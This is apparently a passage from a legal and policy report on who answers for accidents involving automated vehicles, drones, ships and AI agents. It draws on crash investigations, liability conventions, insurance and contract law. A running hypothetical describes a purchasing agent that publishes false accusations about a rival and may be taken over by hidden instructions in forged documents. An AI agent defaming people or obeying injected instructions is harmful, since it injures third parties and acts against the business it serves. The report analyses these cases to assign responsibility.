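The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this problem the "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone buckles in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* that in a highly automated system, the human can end up protecting the technology, because people blame the human operator despite the operator's limited control over the system. This also protects the reputation of the company behind the system, and it can happen without anyone planning it.

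One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the command to close, not that it had closed. Another is the 2009 crash of an Air France flight in the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and pilots who rarely flew by hand at that altitude stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that in both cases, attention to the operators' errors obscured how the system's design had contributed.

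A case fits only if the person blamed had little control and others who had more escaped blame. A capability gap meets the first condition, and it exists before any accident. Whether the others escape blame depends on what courts, investigators and journalists do afterwards.

### Tempe: the driver convicted, the company not charged

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data and cameras to work out the timeline in its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

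| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About 6 | Vasquez looks down toward her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | The classification switches between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle |
| 1.5 | The software treats her as a stationary object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around her |
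| 1.2 | The software predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second, without alerting Vasquez |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds, and the car begins to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been, so it was slow to detect that Herzberg was crossing the road. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. If hard braking could not prevent a collision, the software would not brake hard to reduce the impact. Uber had also deactivated Volvo's built-in emergency braking system.

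The car was about 12 feet from Herzberg when the alert sounded. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. No one could, but Vasquez did not have to rely on the alert. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Vasquez therefore had more control than the people Elish's idea describes, and gave it up by watching her phone.

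Others could have prevented the crash too. Uber had put two employees in each car, but later removed the second. It recorded drivers on camera, but rarely checked the recordings for phone use. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a machine that usually works. It found that Uber had not done enough to counter this. Arizona had no process for assessing the safety of such tests before they began. The NTSB called Vasquez's failure to monitor the road the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight as contributing factors.

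Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, passed the criminal case to Yavapai County because they had worked with Uber before. The Yavapai county attorney wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). She returned the case to Maricopa County and recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

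Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offense of endangerment, and Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) gave her three years of supervised probation and required her to pay restitution for the victims' economic losses. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reported that the offense could later become a misdemeanor. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its Arizona test program.

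Vasquez and Uber both seem to have deserved blame. Uber had made a pedestrian's safety depend on one employee's attention, and it had good reason to expect that attention to lapse. Only Vasquez faced charges, possibly because her failure was much easier to prove. A camera had recorded where she was looking, whereas Uber's failings were spread over several decisions about software, staffing and supervision.

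The records of AI agents may be just as one-sided. A log will usually show which of the importer's employees clicked "approve" and when, but it is much less likely to show who at the software company decided that the approval screen would display a supplier's name without its bank details.

### Nogales: a lever with two functions

The pilot of a drone that crashed near Nogales, Arizona, on 25 April 2006 also made a mistake, but the equipment made it an easy mistake to make. The drone was a Predator B with a 66-foot wingspan that belonged to US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The pilot, who worked for the drone's manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from one console in a ground station while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from another.

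The two consoles had identical levers. On whichever console was being used to fly the aircraft, one lever controlled the fuel. On the other console, the matching lever adjusted the camera and usually stayed in the middle position, which meant "fuel off" when the lever was controlling the engine.

When his console froze, the pilot transferred control to the camera console without consulting the checklist. He missed the step of moving the second lever forward first, and the engine stopped. He could see that the aircraft was losing height but not why, because the main display did not show engine data and every kind of fault triggered the same warning tone. He phoned his instructor, who was in another building.

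The aircraft, now on battery power, shut down its satellite link and the transponder that showed air traffic control where it was. It began to fly the route programmed for a lost connection, but without engine power it sank too low for the ground station to communicate with it. It crashed within 100 yards of a house and injured nobody.

Early coverage blamed one person. FlightGlobal, citing preliminary information from the NTSB, reported that operator error had caused the crash. The fuller findings in NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) still begin with the pilot's failure to use the checklist, but add the instructor's absence and problems at both General Atomics and CBP:

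- The consoles had frozen nine times in three months, including twice on the day of the crash before takeoff. Staff treated this as routine and restarted the system. After the last freeze before takeoff, they swapped a circuit board between the consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the backup.
- A similar General Atomics aircraft, flown by the Coast Guard, had lost its engine in July 2004 after a switch between operating positions cut its fuel. Its crew managed to restart it.
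- The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no such lever, but only 27 on the Predator B. According to Aviation Accident Summaries, CBP had approved him verbally, on condition that his instructor was in the ground station whenever he flew.
- The programmed route for a lost connection was a loop that the aircraft would fly until it ran out of fuel and crashed. The planners had given too little thought to keeping it away from towns.

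The pilot had more control than the person in a typical moral crumple zone. The checklist was at the console, and the NTSB thought he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognized the problem quickly. But a design that lets one skipped step cause an engine failure is poor, and General Atomics had probably had 21 months' warning. The NTSB knew of a proposal to block transfers whenever the two sets of levers were in different positions. This would be safer than a checklist because it would also work when the pilot was in a hurry.

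CBP operated the drone and was also supposed to regulate it, because the FAA had only limited authority over government flights. General Atomics built and maintained the aircraft and supplied the pilot. The CBP staff who oversaw the maintenance lacked the engineering expertise to judge its quality.

The importer would be in a similar position if a law named it the operator of its purchasing agent, because nobody on its staff could check the software company's work. Making an organization responsible instead of an individual therefore helps only if the organization has or can hire the right expertise.

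The NTSB addressed 17 of its 22 recommendations to CBP. These called for better equipment, training and maintenance, and for a backup pilot or someone equally capable to be available during flights. The letter proposed no penalty for the pilot or anyone else, which is normal because the NTSB does not assign fault or liability.

### The Navy's drone boats: one machine, several firms

In 2025 two accidents disrupted US military tests of autonomous boats off California. Official information about them is scarce, so the evidence is weaker than for Tempe or Nogales. The fullest account of the first accident is a passage from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reprinted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026).

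On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat out of a harbor. BlackSea Technologies had built the drone boat, and the defense contractor L3Harris had supplied the software that let it steer itself. The software was supposed to stay off until the drone boat was well out to sea, but it came on in the harbor. It was designed to keep the drone boat 80 meters from every other object, which was impossible while the boat was tied to the one towing it. The drone boat sped up, swerved from side to side and capsized the towboat, throwing its captain into the water. It then turned and drove toward him. Another captain steered his boat between them, and a third boat pulled the man out.

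The captain in the water could not control the drone boat. A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message disabling the lock that kept the self-steering software off. L3Harris said the operator did not work for the company. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said the boat had received "an inadvertent command" but did not answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had sent it.

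In the second accident, a month later, a drone boat stalled during a test. While officials were trying to fix its software, another drone boat rammed it and vaulted over its deck. Reuters, which obtained videos, reported that the rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the two boats. It appeared to be the first high-profile accidental collision between drone boats, according to The Maritime Executive. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents resulted from human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and outside software.

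These accidents fit Elish's idea only in part. The person nearest to the machine in June was the towboat's captain, who was the victim. The dock operator is closer to being a crumple zone, since Manson calls the error a "fat-finger mistake". That description is probably accurate, but it leaves out the designers who allowed one mistaken message to remove the lock. The remedy was a physical button on the boats to block accidental commands and a prominent display of which mode they were in.

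The largest known penalty fell on a company, L3Harris. After the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth close to $20 million with the company, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The Pentagon did not explain the decision, so it is unclear whether L3Harris was mainly at fault or was just the easiest supplier to suspend.

When several firms supply parts of one machine, each can truthfully say that its part was only one of the causes. The same is true of the importer's purchasing agent, which also depends on several firms. The military had the best chance of finding a dangerous combination in the boats, because it had decided to combine these products and test them. For the purchasing agent, the software company would have the best chance, rather than the importer.

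### Alauda: a kill switch that needed a signal

The drone that flew out of control at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England on 4 July 2019 is a clear exception to the moral crumple zone. An Australian company trading as Alauda Racing built and flew the drone, a 95-kilogram scale model of a planned flying race car. The company had a chief executive, one permanent employee and several part-time students. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), a report by the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), describes the flight.

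The drone took off in front of about 200 guests. About a minute later, the pilot realized that it was no longer responding. A colleague beside him tried the kill switch, which had no effect. The drone climbed until its battery ran down at about 8,000 feet, in airspace where aircraft wait to land at Gatwick Airport. It then fell into a wheat field 40 meters from occupied houses.

The drone climbed because it was designed to level itself and keep its last throttle setting if it lost contact with the pilot. The kill switch was supposed to deal with this danger, but it could cut the power only if it received a radio signal, and nobody could tell in advance whether the signal would get through. The switch had worked on the ground before the flight, but the company had not tested its range, as it had for the main controls. The AAIB's examiner found burnt insulation and misaligned components in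 both systems, which failed even the industry standard for non-critical electronics. The investigators never established why the pilot lost control, according to a summary of the AAIB's *Final Report UAV vicinity Goodwood West Sussex UK 4 july 2019* (2021).

A switch that stops the machine when it loses its signal would have been safer here, although it might also have brought the drone down during a brief loss of contact. AI agents can use this kind of switch with much less risk. The software company could give the purchasing agent a payment credential that expires every ten minutes unless a separate monitoring system renews it. If the monitoring failed, payments would stop, and the importer would at worst miss an order.

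The company had the best opportunity to prevent the accident. Its safety case, the document it submitted to show that the flight would be safe, implied that the Australian aviation regulator required tests and inspections of the drone, but the regulator told the AAIB that it had not specifically assessed the aircraft. Under the safety case, every safety observer was also to have a kill switch, but there was only one. The day before the accident, the company's other drone had lost power and landed hard. The company did not report this, although the rules required it to, and moved the electronic control box from the damaged drone into the one that later flew out of control.

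The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) could also have prevented the accident. Its staff had warned the company that the flight posed a high risk to the public and that critical recovery systems seemed to be missing. They had also asked the Australian regulator about the company, but it wanted the company's permission before releasing any information. The CAA then relied on the company's own documents and approved the flights on 3 July without inspecting the drone. Two of its staff came to watch the next day and asked to attend the pre-flight briefing, but the company refused because there was too little time.

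Most of the AAIB's criticism concerns the company and the CAA, and 13 of its 15 recommendations were addressed to the CAA, according to Silicon UK's *Drone 'Entered Gatwick Airspace' After Losing Control*. Urban Air Mobility News lists another, that the company change how it designs, builds and tests its aircraft. The CAA withdrew its approval of the flights on the day of the accident. The pilot, who was 22 and had 20 hours' flying experience, would have been easy to blame, because the video shows the drone reaching 25 meters per second when the limit was 11.

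### When blame collects on one person

In these accidents, blame fell on a single person mainly in an early news report and in a criminal court. Safety investigators considered more causes because their job is to prevent future accidents. A prosecutor has to prove that a particular defendant committed a particular crime, which is easier against a driver who was recorded on video than against a company whose mistakes were spread over several departments.

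One obvious weakness of the comparison is that only the Tempe crash killed anyone. Prosecutors might have looked for a culprit at Goodwood too if the drone had landed on the houses. Five accidents are also too few to show how common moral crumple zones are. But they suggest that Elish's first condition is often only partly true, because Vasquez and the Predator's pilot both had a real chance to prevent the accident. The stronger part of her argument is that a human error can distract attention from the people who made the error likely or dangerous.

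A government that wanted to learn from accidents with AI agents could have them investigated by a body separate from the prosecutors. American law goes further and bars anyone from using an NTSB report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. This may encourage witnesses to speak openly, but it also prevents an injured person from relying in court on what may be the best account of the accident.

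### The taxi that police could not ticket

When a driverless taxi makes a mistake, there is no human aboard to blame. In September 2025, police checking for drunk drivers in San Bruno, California, saw a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, make an illegal U-turn. The officers could not write a ticket without a driver, so they reported the error to Waymo.

California law did define the operator of a car with nobody in the driver's seat as the person who causes its self-driving technology to engage. This definition doesn't much help an officer at the roadside, who cannot tell who that person is and has nobody to hand a ticket to.

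The legislature had already passed a remedy in 2024, Assembly Bill 1777, but it did not take effect until 1 July 2026. Police may now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the company responsible for the self-driving system, which must forward it to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice carries no fine, but the department can use it in deciding whether to restrict or suspend the company's permit. In 2023, the department suspended the permits of Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco.

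The notice carries no fine, but a fine of a few hundred dollars would hardly affect Alphabet. The notice is more useful as information. The software error behind one illegal U-turn can affect every car in the fleet, so correcting it can improve them all, whereas a ticket may improve the habits of one human driver. Similarly, a purchasing agent that accepts a certain kind of forged document does so for every customer who rents it, and one correction can fix the problem for all of them. But the system works only if the regulator reads the notices and is willing to act on a pattern of small errors before someone is hurt.

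### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is the most complete legislative answer to these problems, and some proposals treat it as a model for AI agents. It protects the person in the driver's seat and makes a company responsible for how the car drives itself.

A car must first pass a "self-driving test", which requires it to be able to travel safely and legally with no human controlling it or watching the road to intervene immediately. The government must also publish safety principles intended to make the cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorized car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", typically the manufacturer or software developer. This company must be of good repute, have enough money to meet its obligations, and ensure the car continues to pass the test.

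Some of these cars will need a person aboard who can take over. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge. While the car is driving itself, the user-in-charge generally commits no offense if it speeds or runs a red light. They are still responsible for duties unrelated to driving, such as insuring the car and making sure children wear seat belts.

The car can issue a "transition demand" for the user-in-charge to take over, and must allow enough time to do so. A user-in-charge who ignores the demand becomes responsible for the driving when that time runs out, but the car must still be able to deal safely with the lack of a response. An alert 0.2 seconds before impact, as in Tempe, could not satisfy these rules.

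A licensed operator must detect and respond to problems on journeys with no user-in-charge. This fills the gap that the San Bruno police found. If a car driving itself does something that would be an offense if a human driver did it, that counts as a "traffic infraction". The government can then order the company to correct the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw its authorization.

The Act would not have protected Vasquez, because Uber's car needed someone to watch the road and intervene at once. It would have failed the self-driving test, and she would have remained its driver in law. The test is the most useful idea in the Act because it prevents a company from claiming that its car drives itself while relying on a human to catch the car's mistakes. The Act also restricts marketing terms that could lead drivers to think an unauthorized car can drive itself. But test drivers could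 still face the kind of blame Elish describes, and a company could still give them a nearly impossible job.

Under the same distinction, a software company that advertised an agent as able to buy goods unattended could not then blame the importer for failing to watch it overnight. If the agent needed watching, the company would have to say so, and the importer could decide whether it was still worth renting.

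The Act relies mainly on regulatory penalties against companies. A company is not guilty of dangerous driving when its software drives badly, but it commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information that matters to safety. The offense is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. Under a similar rule for drones, Alauda's untrue statements could have led to a prosecution. Criminal law seems sensible here, since a regulator that depends on a company's documents needs some way to deter lies.

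The Act became law in May 2024, but most of this is not yet in operation because the main provisions depend on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it expected to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, and would allow small commercial trials of taxis and buses with no safety driver from spring 2026. On that timetable, the immunity for users-in-charge will have no practical record before late 2027, and nobody yet knows how much time a transition demand will have to give a person who has stopped watching the road to take over.

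## Directing claims to one party and making it insure

Some laws on ships and aircraft specify in advance who will pay for an accident. The victim must show that the ship or aircraft caused the damage, but not that anybody was careless. If the law also bars claims against everyone else involved, lawyers call this channelling, because every claim for that kind of harm goes to one party. The purpose of channelling is to compensate victims quickly, without first establishing who was to blame.

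### Oil from tankers

The best-developed example is the 1992 Civil Liability Convention, whose text appears in IOPC Funds' *Liability and Compensation for Oil Pollution Damage* (2025). If a tanker spills oil, its registered owner must pay, even if another firm hired the crew and chose the route. The owner can avoid liability only by proving one of a few defenses, such as war, an exceptional natural disaster, or sabotage that wholly caused the spill.

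Victims generally cannot sue the crew, the pilot, the salvors, the ship's manager or operator, or the charterer (the company that hired the ship). Any of these parties loses this protection only by intending the damage, or by acting recklessly and knowing that such damage would probably result. The owner can still try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, but the victims do not have to wait for that dispute to end.

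In return, the owner's liability is capped at 4.51 million Special Drawing Rights (SDR, an International Monetary Fund unit worth somewhat more than a US dollar) for a ship of up to 5,000 tons, plus 631 SDR for each further ton. For a 20,000-ton tanker, the cap is about 14 million SDR. The maximum is 89.77 million SDR, reached at about 140,000 tons. If claims exceed the cap, each victim receives the same proportion of their loss.

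An owner loses the cap only through a personal act that meets the same test of intent or knowing recklessness. Ordinary carelessness or a crew member's recklessness is not enough. This rule favors owners, but it also helps insurers, who can price a policy much more easily if they know the most they might have to pay.

A tanker carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must be insured. The flag state may not let the ship trade without a certificate of insurance, and other countries must make sure that foreign tankers using their ports are insured. Victims can sue the insurer directly. The insurer must pay even if the owner is bankrupt or broke the terms of the policy, but it can refuse if the owner caused the spill deliberately. Its liability stays capped even when the owner has lost the right to the cap.

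These rules largely solve the problem of owners that are shell companies, since victims need only a solvent insurer. The owners of the cable that the *Eagle S* broke had no such scheme, which helps explain why they are claiming from the ship's officers. If the tanker had spilled its cargo instead, the victims could have claimed from its insurer, provided its insurance certificate was genuine.

Damage from a large spill can exceed any shipowner's liability cap, so companies that receive oil by sea pay into an international fund. This fund raises the total available for one spill to 203 million SDR, and some countries belong to a further fund that raises it to 750 million SDR. By 2025 the funds had dealt with nearly 160 incidents and paid out about $1 billion.

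### Other ways to choose who pays

Three other laws make different choices. The 2001 bunker-oil convention, reproduced in the Local Vessels Advisory Committee's *Consultation Paper on Implementation of the International Convention on Civil Liability* (2009), covers spills of fuel burned by ships other than tankers. The Rome Convention, or *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), covers damage on the ground and has 51 parties. Britain's *Civil Aviation Act 1982, Section 76* covers similar damage.

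| | Tanker oil | Bunker oil | Rome Convention | British Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Registered owner | Registered owner, bareboat charterer, manager and operator, each for the whole loss | Operator, presumed to be the registered owner | Owner, or a long-term hirer |
| Cap | Rises with tonnage | Whatever other law sets | Rises with weight | None in this section |
| How the cap is lost | Intent or knowing recklessness | Depends on the other law | Intent to cause damage, or wrongful taking of the aircraft | No cap to lose |
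| Insurance | Compulsory above 2,000 tons of oil | Compulsory for the registered owner above 1,000 gross tons | Each country may require it | Not in this section |
| Suing the insurer | Yes | Yes | Only in a few cases, such as bankruptcy | Not in this section |

The bunker-oil convention lets victims choose whom to sue. One option is the bareboat charterer, which hires a ship without a crew and runs it as its own, so it may have more money and more control than the registered owner. But the convention has no list of people protected from claims, and four companies may each need insurance against the same spill, although the law requires only one to have it.

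The bunker-oil convention also covers only oil. In April 2026, IMO's Legal Committee noted that this leaves out the alternative fuels ships increasingly use, according to The Nautical Institute's *Legal Issues at the IMO* (2026).

Under the Rome Convention, the operator is whoever was using the aircraft, unless the person who supplied it kept control of its navigation, in which case the supplier is the operator. A victim does not have to work out which applies, because the registered owner must pay unless it proves that someone else was the operator and, as far as court procedure allows, brings that party into the case. This puts the burden of proof on the party most likely to have the rental contract. If someone uses an aircraft without permission, the person entitled to control it is also liable, unless that person took due care to prevent the unauthorized use.

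Under the British Act, the owner of an aircraft must pay for damage it causes on land or water, without proof of negligence, unless the victim's own negligence contributed. If somebody else was legally at fault, the owner can recover the money from them. If Alauda's runaway drone had hit a house near Goodwood, the residents could have claimed from the drone's owner without knowing anything about its kill switch.

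### The *Erika*: claims beyond the registered owner

On 12 December 1999 the *Erika*, a 24-year-old tanker carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil, sank off Brittany after its structure failed in bad weather. The oil reached several hundred kilometers of coast. The registered owner was a Maltese company, according to the case summary in the CML CMI Database. A Bahamian company managed the ship commercially, and a third company handled maintenance and crew. RINA, an Italian classification society (a firm that inspects and certifies ships), had certified the tanker. The oil company Total had chartered it after an internal check called vetting.

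Under the convention, claims should normally have gone to the Maltese company, its insurer and the international fund. But French criminal courts can also award compensation, and they convicted RINA, Total, and the people running the owning and maintenance companies of causing pollution. In 2010 the Paris Court of Appeal excused Total from paying compensation because it was a charterer and had only been negligent.

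The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for such cases, reversed this part of the decision in September 2012. It held that Total had lost its protection by acting recklessly. Proper vetting would have revealed that the ship was unfit for Atlantic storms and shown signs of more serious defects. According to the IOPC Funds, the court ruled that all the liable parties, even RINA, could in principle use the convention's protection but had lost it through recklessness.

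The court's reading of the exception seems too broad. The convention requires knowledge that damage would probably result, but the findings about vetting mostly concern what Total would have learned if it had vetted the ship properly. The ruling may also discourage voluntary safety checks, since a charterer that inspects a ship badly leaves more evidence against itself than one that never inspects. Still, the convention would be hard to defend if it protected a large oil company that had ignored clear warnings about an old ship.

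The victims had good reason to pursue parties other than the owner. ITIC's *Erika* (2024) puts the total damage at roughly €500 million, but the IOPC Funds (2019) reported compensation of €129.7 million, about a quarter of that. The conventions then capped compensation at 135 million SDR per spill.

The French criminal proceedings led to awards of €203.8 million, according to the IOPC Funds (2019). This included €4.3 million for harm to nature, which the convention covers only to the extent that somebody pays for reasonable repairs or loses profit. A scheme that promises quick payment may therefore still give victims reason to sue if its cap is too low or its definition of damage is too narrow. The final ruling on Total came almost 13 years after the spill.

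### Who would pay for an uncrewed ship

These pollution rules need little change for uncrewed ships, because they do not depend on what anybody aboard did. Collisions are harder because a victim must usually prove fault, which may be almost impossible if software was steering and nobody can reconstruct its decision.

Carey (2023), in *Contractual and tortious maritime liability regimes and the introduction of autonomous vessels*, proposes making the owner or bareboat charterer of a fully autonomous ship strictly liable for collisions, in return for a cap on that liability. She compares the software to a dog, which cannot explain why it bit someone, though its owner may have to pay. She also argues that such ships should count as inherently dangerous until somebody shows that they are safer than crewed ones. Accident statistics record the collisions that human error caused but not those that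 crews prevented.

On Carey's analysis, a company that runs a remote operations centre for a shipowner is the owner's agent, so the owner is liable if one of the company's employees causes a collision. The general convention on limits for maritime claims also extends the owner's cap on liability to anyone whose mistakes the owner is responsible for, so the remote operator should be able to use it.

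The software supplier is more exposed. Carey treats it as the seller of a product, not as the owner's agent or employee, so the cap does not protect it. A victim could sue it for a defective product and claim the full loss. If the supplier's contract requires the shipowner to reimburse it, the owner could pay more than its cap. Carey therefore wants to channel claims to the owner, who could still enforce its contract with the supplier. She concedes that this may reduce the pressure on software companies to make their products safe.

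Under the pollution conventions, a remote operator's liability could depend on the type of ship rather than on how much control the operator had. Suppose one company steers both a tanker and a container ship from the same room. If its employee runs the tanker aground, the 1992 convention probably protects the company, because victims cannot sue managers, operators or others who perform services for the ship. If the same employee runs the container ship aground and its fuel leaks, the bunker-oil convention probably makes the company liable as a manager or operator.

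A software supplier might also claim protection under the tanker convention. Its argument that it performs services for the ship would be weak if it sold the navigation system years ago, but stronger if it monitors and updates the system every day. The French courts' willingness to let RINA invoke the protection might help a supplier that does this daily work. IMO could settle such questions in its liability treaties. Its Legal Committee approved an updated plan for its work on autonomous ships in April 2026, according to Polski Rejestr Statków's *Biuletyn IMO nr 6/2026* (2026).

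Strict liability also works less well between two ships than between a ship and a bystander. Carey gives the example of a supertanker that is 80% at fault for a collision with a fishing boat. If each had to pay for all the other's damage, the fishing boat could owe far more than the supertanker. As one alternative, she considers keeping liability based on fault but making the autonomous ship's owner prove that it was not negligent.

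The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, expects strict liability for aircraft to keep working when nobody is aboard. Its *Aviation Autonomy* (2026) recommends no special scheme for compensating people on the ground. The Commission thinks claims against designers and manufacturers need more attention, and has left them to a wider review of product liability that began in 2025.

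### Who would be the owner of an AI agent

A registered shipowner is easy to identify because the owner's name is in the register, whatever the arrangements behind it. No similar register exists for AI agents, so a law that made "the owner" pay would not settle who was liable for the importer's night, because the model and the standing instructions belong to different companies.

A register could settle this by requiring one party to enter its name before an agent could make payments or publish. For a rented agent, the software company seems the better choice because it can spread the cost of insurance over many customers, and the rival would not need to know which customer was responsible. The software company could then recover money from an importer that gave the agent a reckless goal.

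The aircraft rules offer another way to choose. Under both the Rome Convention and the British Act, a rental starts to shift responsibility to the customer at 14 days. Time alone would be a poor test for software, because the supplier can keep changing an agent throughout the rental. But the British Act shifts liability only if none of the aircraft's crew works for the owner. A software company that keeps updating an agent's instructions is like an owner that rents out an aircraft with its own pilot, so it should stay liable however long the rental lasts.

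The Rome Convention's rule on unauthorized use would suit agents that outsiders have hijacked. If the forged documents contained hidden instructions that took over the purchasing agent, the software company would have to pay unless it proved it had taken due care to prevent this. The tanker convention's defense for deliberate acts by outsiders is riskier to copy. It applies only if the outsider caused all of the damage, but a court that read it loosely might excuse the software company almost every time a fraudster was involved.

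These laws mainly protect outsiders who suffer physical damage or pollution, so they offer the importer limited help. The rival is an outsider, and a rule that made the registered party pay for false accusations would help the rival. The $40,000 deposit is different because the importer chose to rent the agent and could have negotiated over who would bear such a loss. If the importer were the registered owner, it would have a claim only against itself. The rental contract and the importer's own insurance seem better suited to covering that loss.

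Guaranteed compensation can also attract people who arrange to be harmed. Carey recounts that the medieval Rolls of Oléron divided the damage equally when a moving ship accidentally struck one at anchor, so that nobody would profit by leaving a decayed old ship in the way of a better one. Someone could bait an AI agent into publishing a falsehood about them and then claim compensation. A compensation rule would need to reduce or refuse payment to such people, as the tanker convention does for victims who cause their own losses.

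### Whether insurers can price the risk

A tanker's tonnage gives a rough idea of how much oil it could spill, so it is a sensible basis for a cap on liability. An AI agent has no tonnage, so its cap needs another basis. Its spending limit could serve for payments, but an agent with no budget can still ruin somebody's reputation. A fixed sum for each victim might work better for false accusations.

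The cap would also need a definition of a single incident. The tanker convention counts a series of events with the same origin as one incident. If a faulty model update caused 1,000 agents to publish false accusations on the same night, then under this definition, 1,000 victims might have to share one cap. Counting each accusation separately would be fairer to them, but an insurer could then face 1,000 large claims at once.

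Shared faults are probably the greatest difficulty for insurers. Tankers do not usually sink at the same time for the same reason, but one bad update can make many AI agents fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 agents, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance a year of causing a $40,000 loss. It should expect to pay about $400,000 a year, or $40 per agent, and if the losses are independent, the total will seldom be very far from that. But if a bad update makes a tenth of the agents fail, the insurer owes $40 million, which is a hundred years of expected claims.

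Insurers also need records of past losses. Hong Kong's Marine Department was able to propose exempting local vessels from compulsory bunker-oil insurance because it knew they had caused only five spills in five years. Regulators have no comparable count for AI agents. Businesses that responded to the Law Commission stressed that insurers would need data on drone incidents, and the commission asked the government to consider this need in its review of drone insurance. The commission also wants the review to cover pilots who fly several drones at once, since this may change the risk. An insurer covering AI agents would want to know how many agents each person supervises.

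In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel. If the importer's insurer had adopted it, the importer would probably have had to pay its rival's claim itself.

In 2025 Armilla, a company that assesses AI systems, began offering specialist insurance, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, for AI tools that perform worse than expected. This could help with an agent that deteriorates after an update, but might not help with one that had always been poor at spotting forged documents, because its performance would not have fallen.

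If a government made insurance compulsory while most insurers excluded the risk, small firms might be unable to run agents legally. The shipping conventions allow other financial security, such as a bank guarantee, but a small importer could find that just as hard to get. A government could begin with a low cap and have AI companies pay into a common fund for larger losses, as companies that receive oil do. The fund would have to be large enough to cover the losses from a fault in a widely used model.

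Compulsory insurance could also make agents safer, since an insurer can charge more for an agent with no spending limit or refuse to cover it. But under rules like the tanker convention's, the insurer would still have to pay the rival if the software company had promised a limit and then switched it off. The insurer would therefore need to keep checking that the limit was working after it sold the policy.

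## Who answers for an AI agent under present law

The liability rules for tankers and aircraft do not cover AI agents, so the importer and its rival would have to rely on general law. The $40,000 deposit is mainly a matter of contract law, which has dealt with automated buying and selling for decades, and the answer is fairly clear. The false accusation is mainly a matter of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, which usually requires proof that a person was careless. Few judgments help with either. The Ninth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, observed in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026) that there was "little to no existing caselaw" directly on how to ascribe responsibility for AI agents.

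### The deposit: whose contract was it?

Under American law, the importer's agent could have made a binding contract with the second agent's owner even though nobody at the importer knew about the purchase. The law has allowed such contracts since at least 2000, when Congress passed the E-SIGN Act on electronic signatures. The Act defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts wholly or partly without an individual's review at the time. The law firm Baker McKenzie considers this definition broad enough to cover modern AI agents. A court may not refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent formed it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Nearly every state has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual was aware of it.

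The E-SIGN Act does not explain when an action is attributable to someone. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on trade law, offers an answer in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a text that countries can copy into their own legislation. The UN General Assembly recommended it to all countries in December 2024. Article 7 has four parts:

- If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's actions, that procedure applies.
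- If they have not, the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- An unexpected outcome is not enough, by itself, to deny attribution.
- Other law decides what follows from attributing an action to someone, including who is liable.

UNCITRAL's guide to the Model Law explains that "the person who uses the system" means whoever has the strongest link to the action. Relevant factors include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what the contract was for, and what is customary in the trade. That person need not have known what the system was doing step by step. They also need not be considered the system's operator, so the Model Law can be used to identify the buyer without deciding who operated the system.

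The importer is the user on most of these factors. It put the agent to work and wanted the goods. The software company controlled more of the settings but had no use for the goods. If the seller had been honest, the importer would almost certainly have had to complete the purchase. This seems fair, because a seller cannot see an agent's instructions or judge how well it works, whereas the importer could have set a spending limit.

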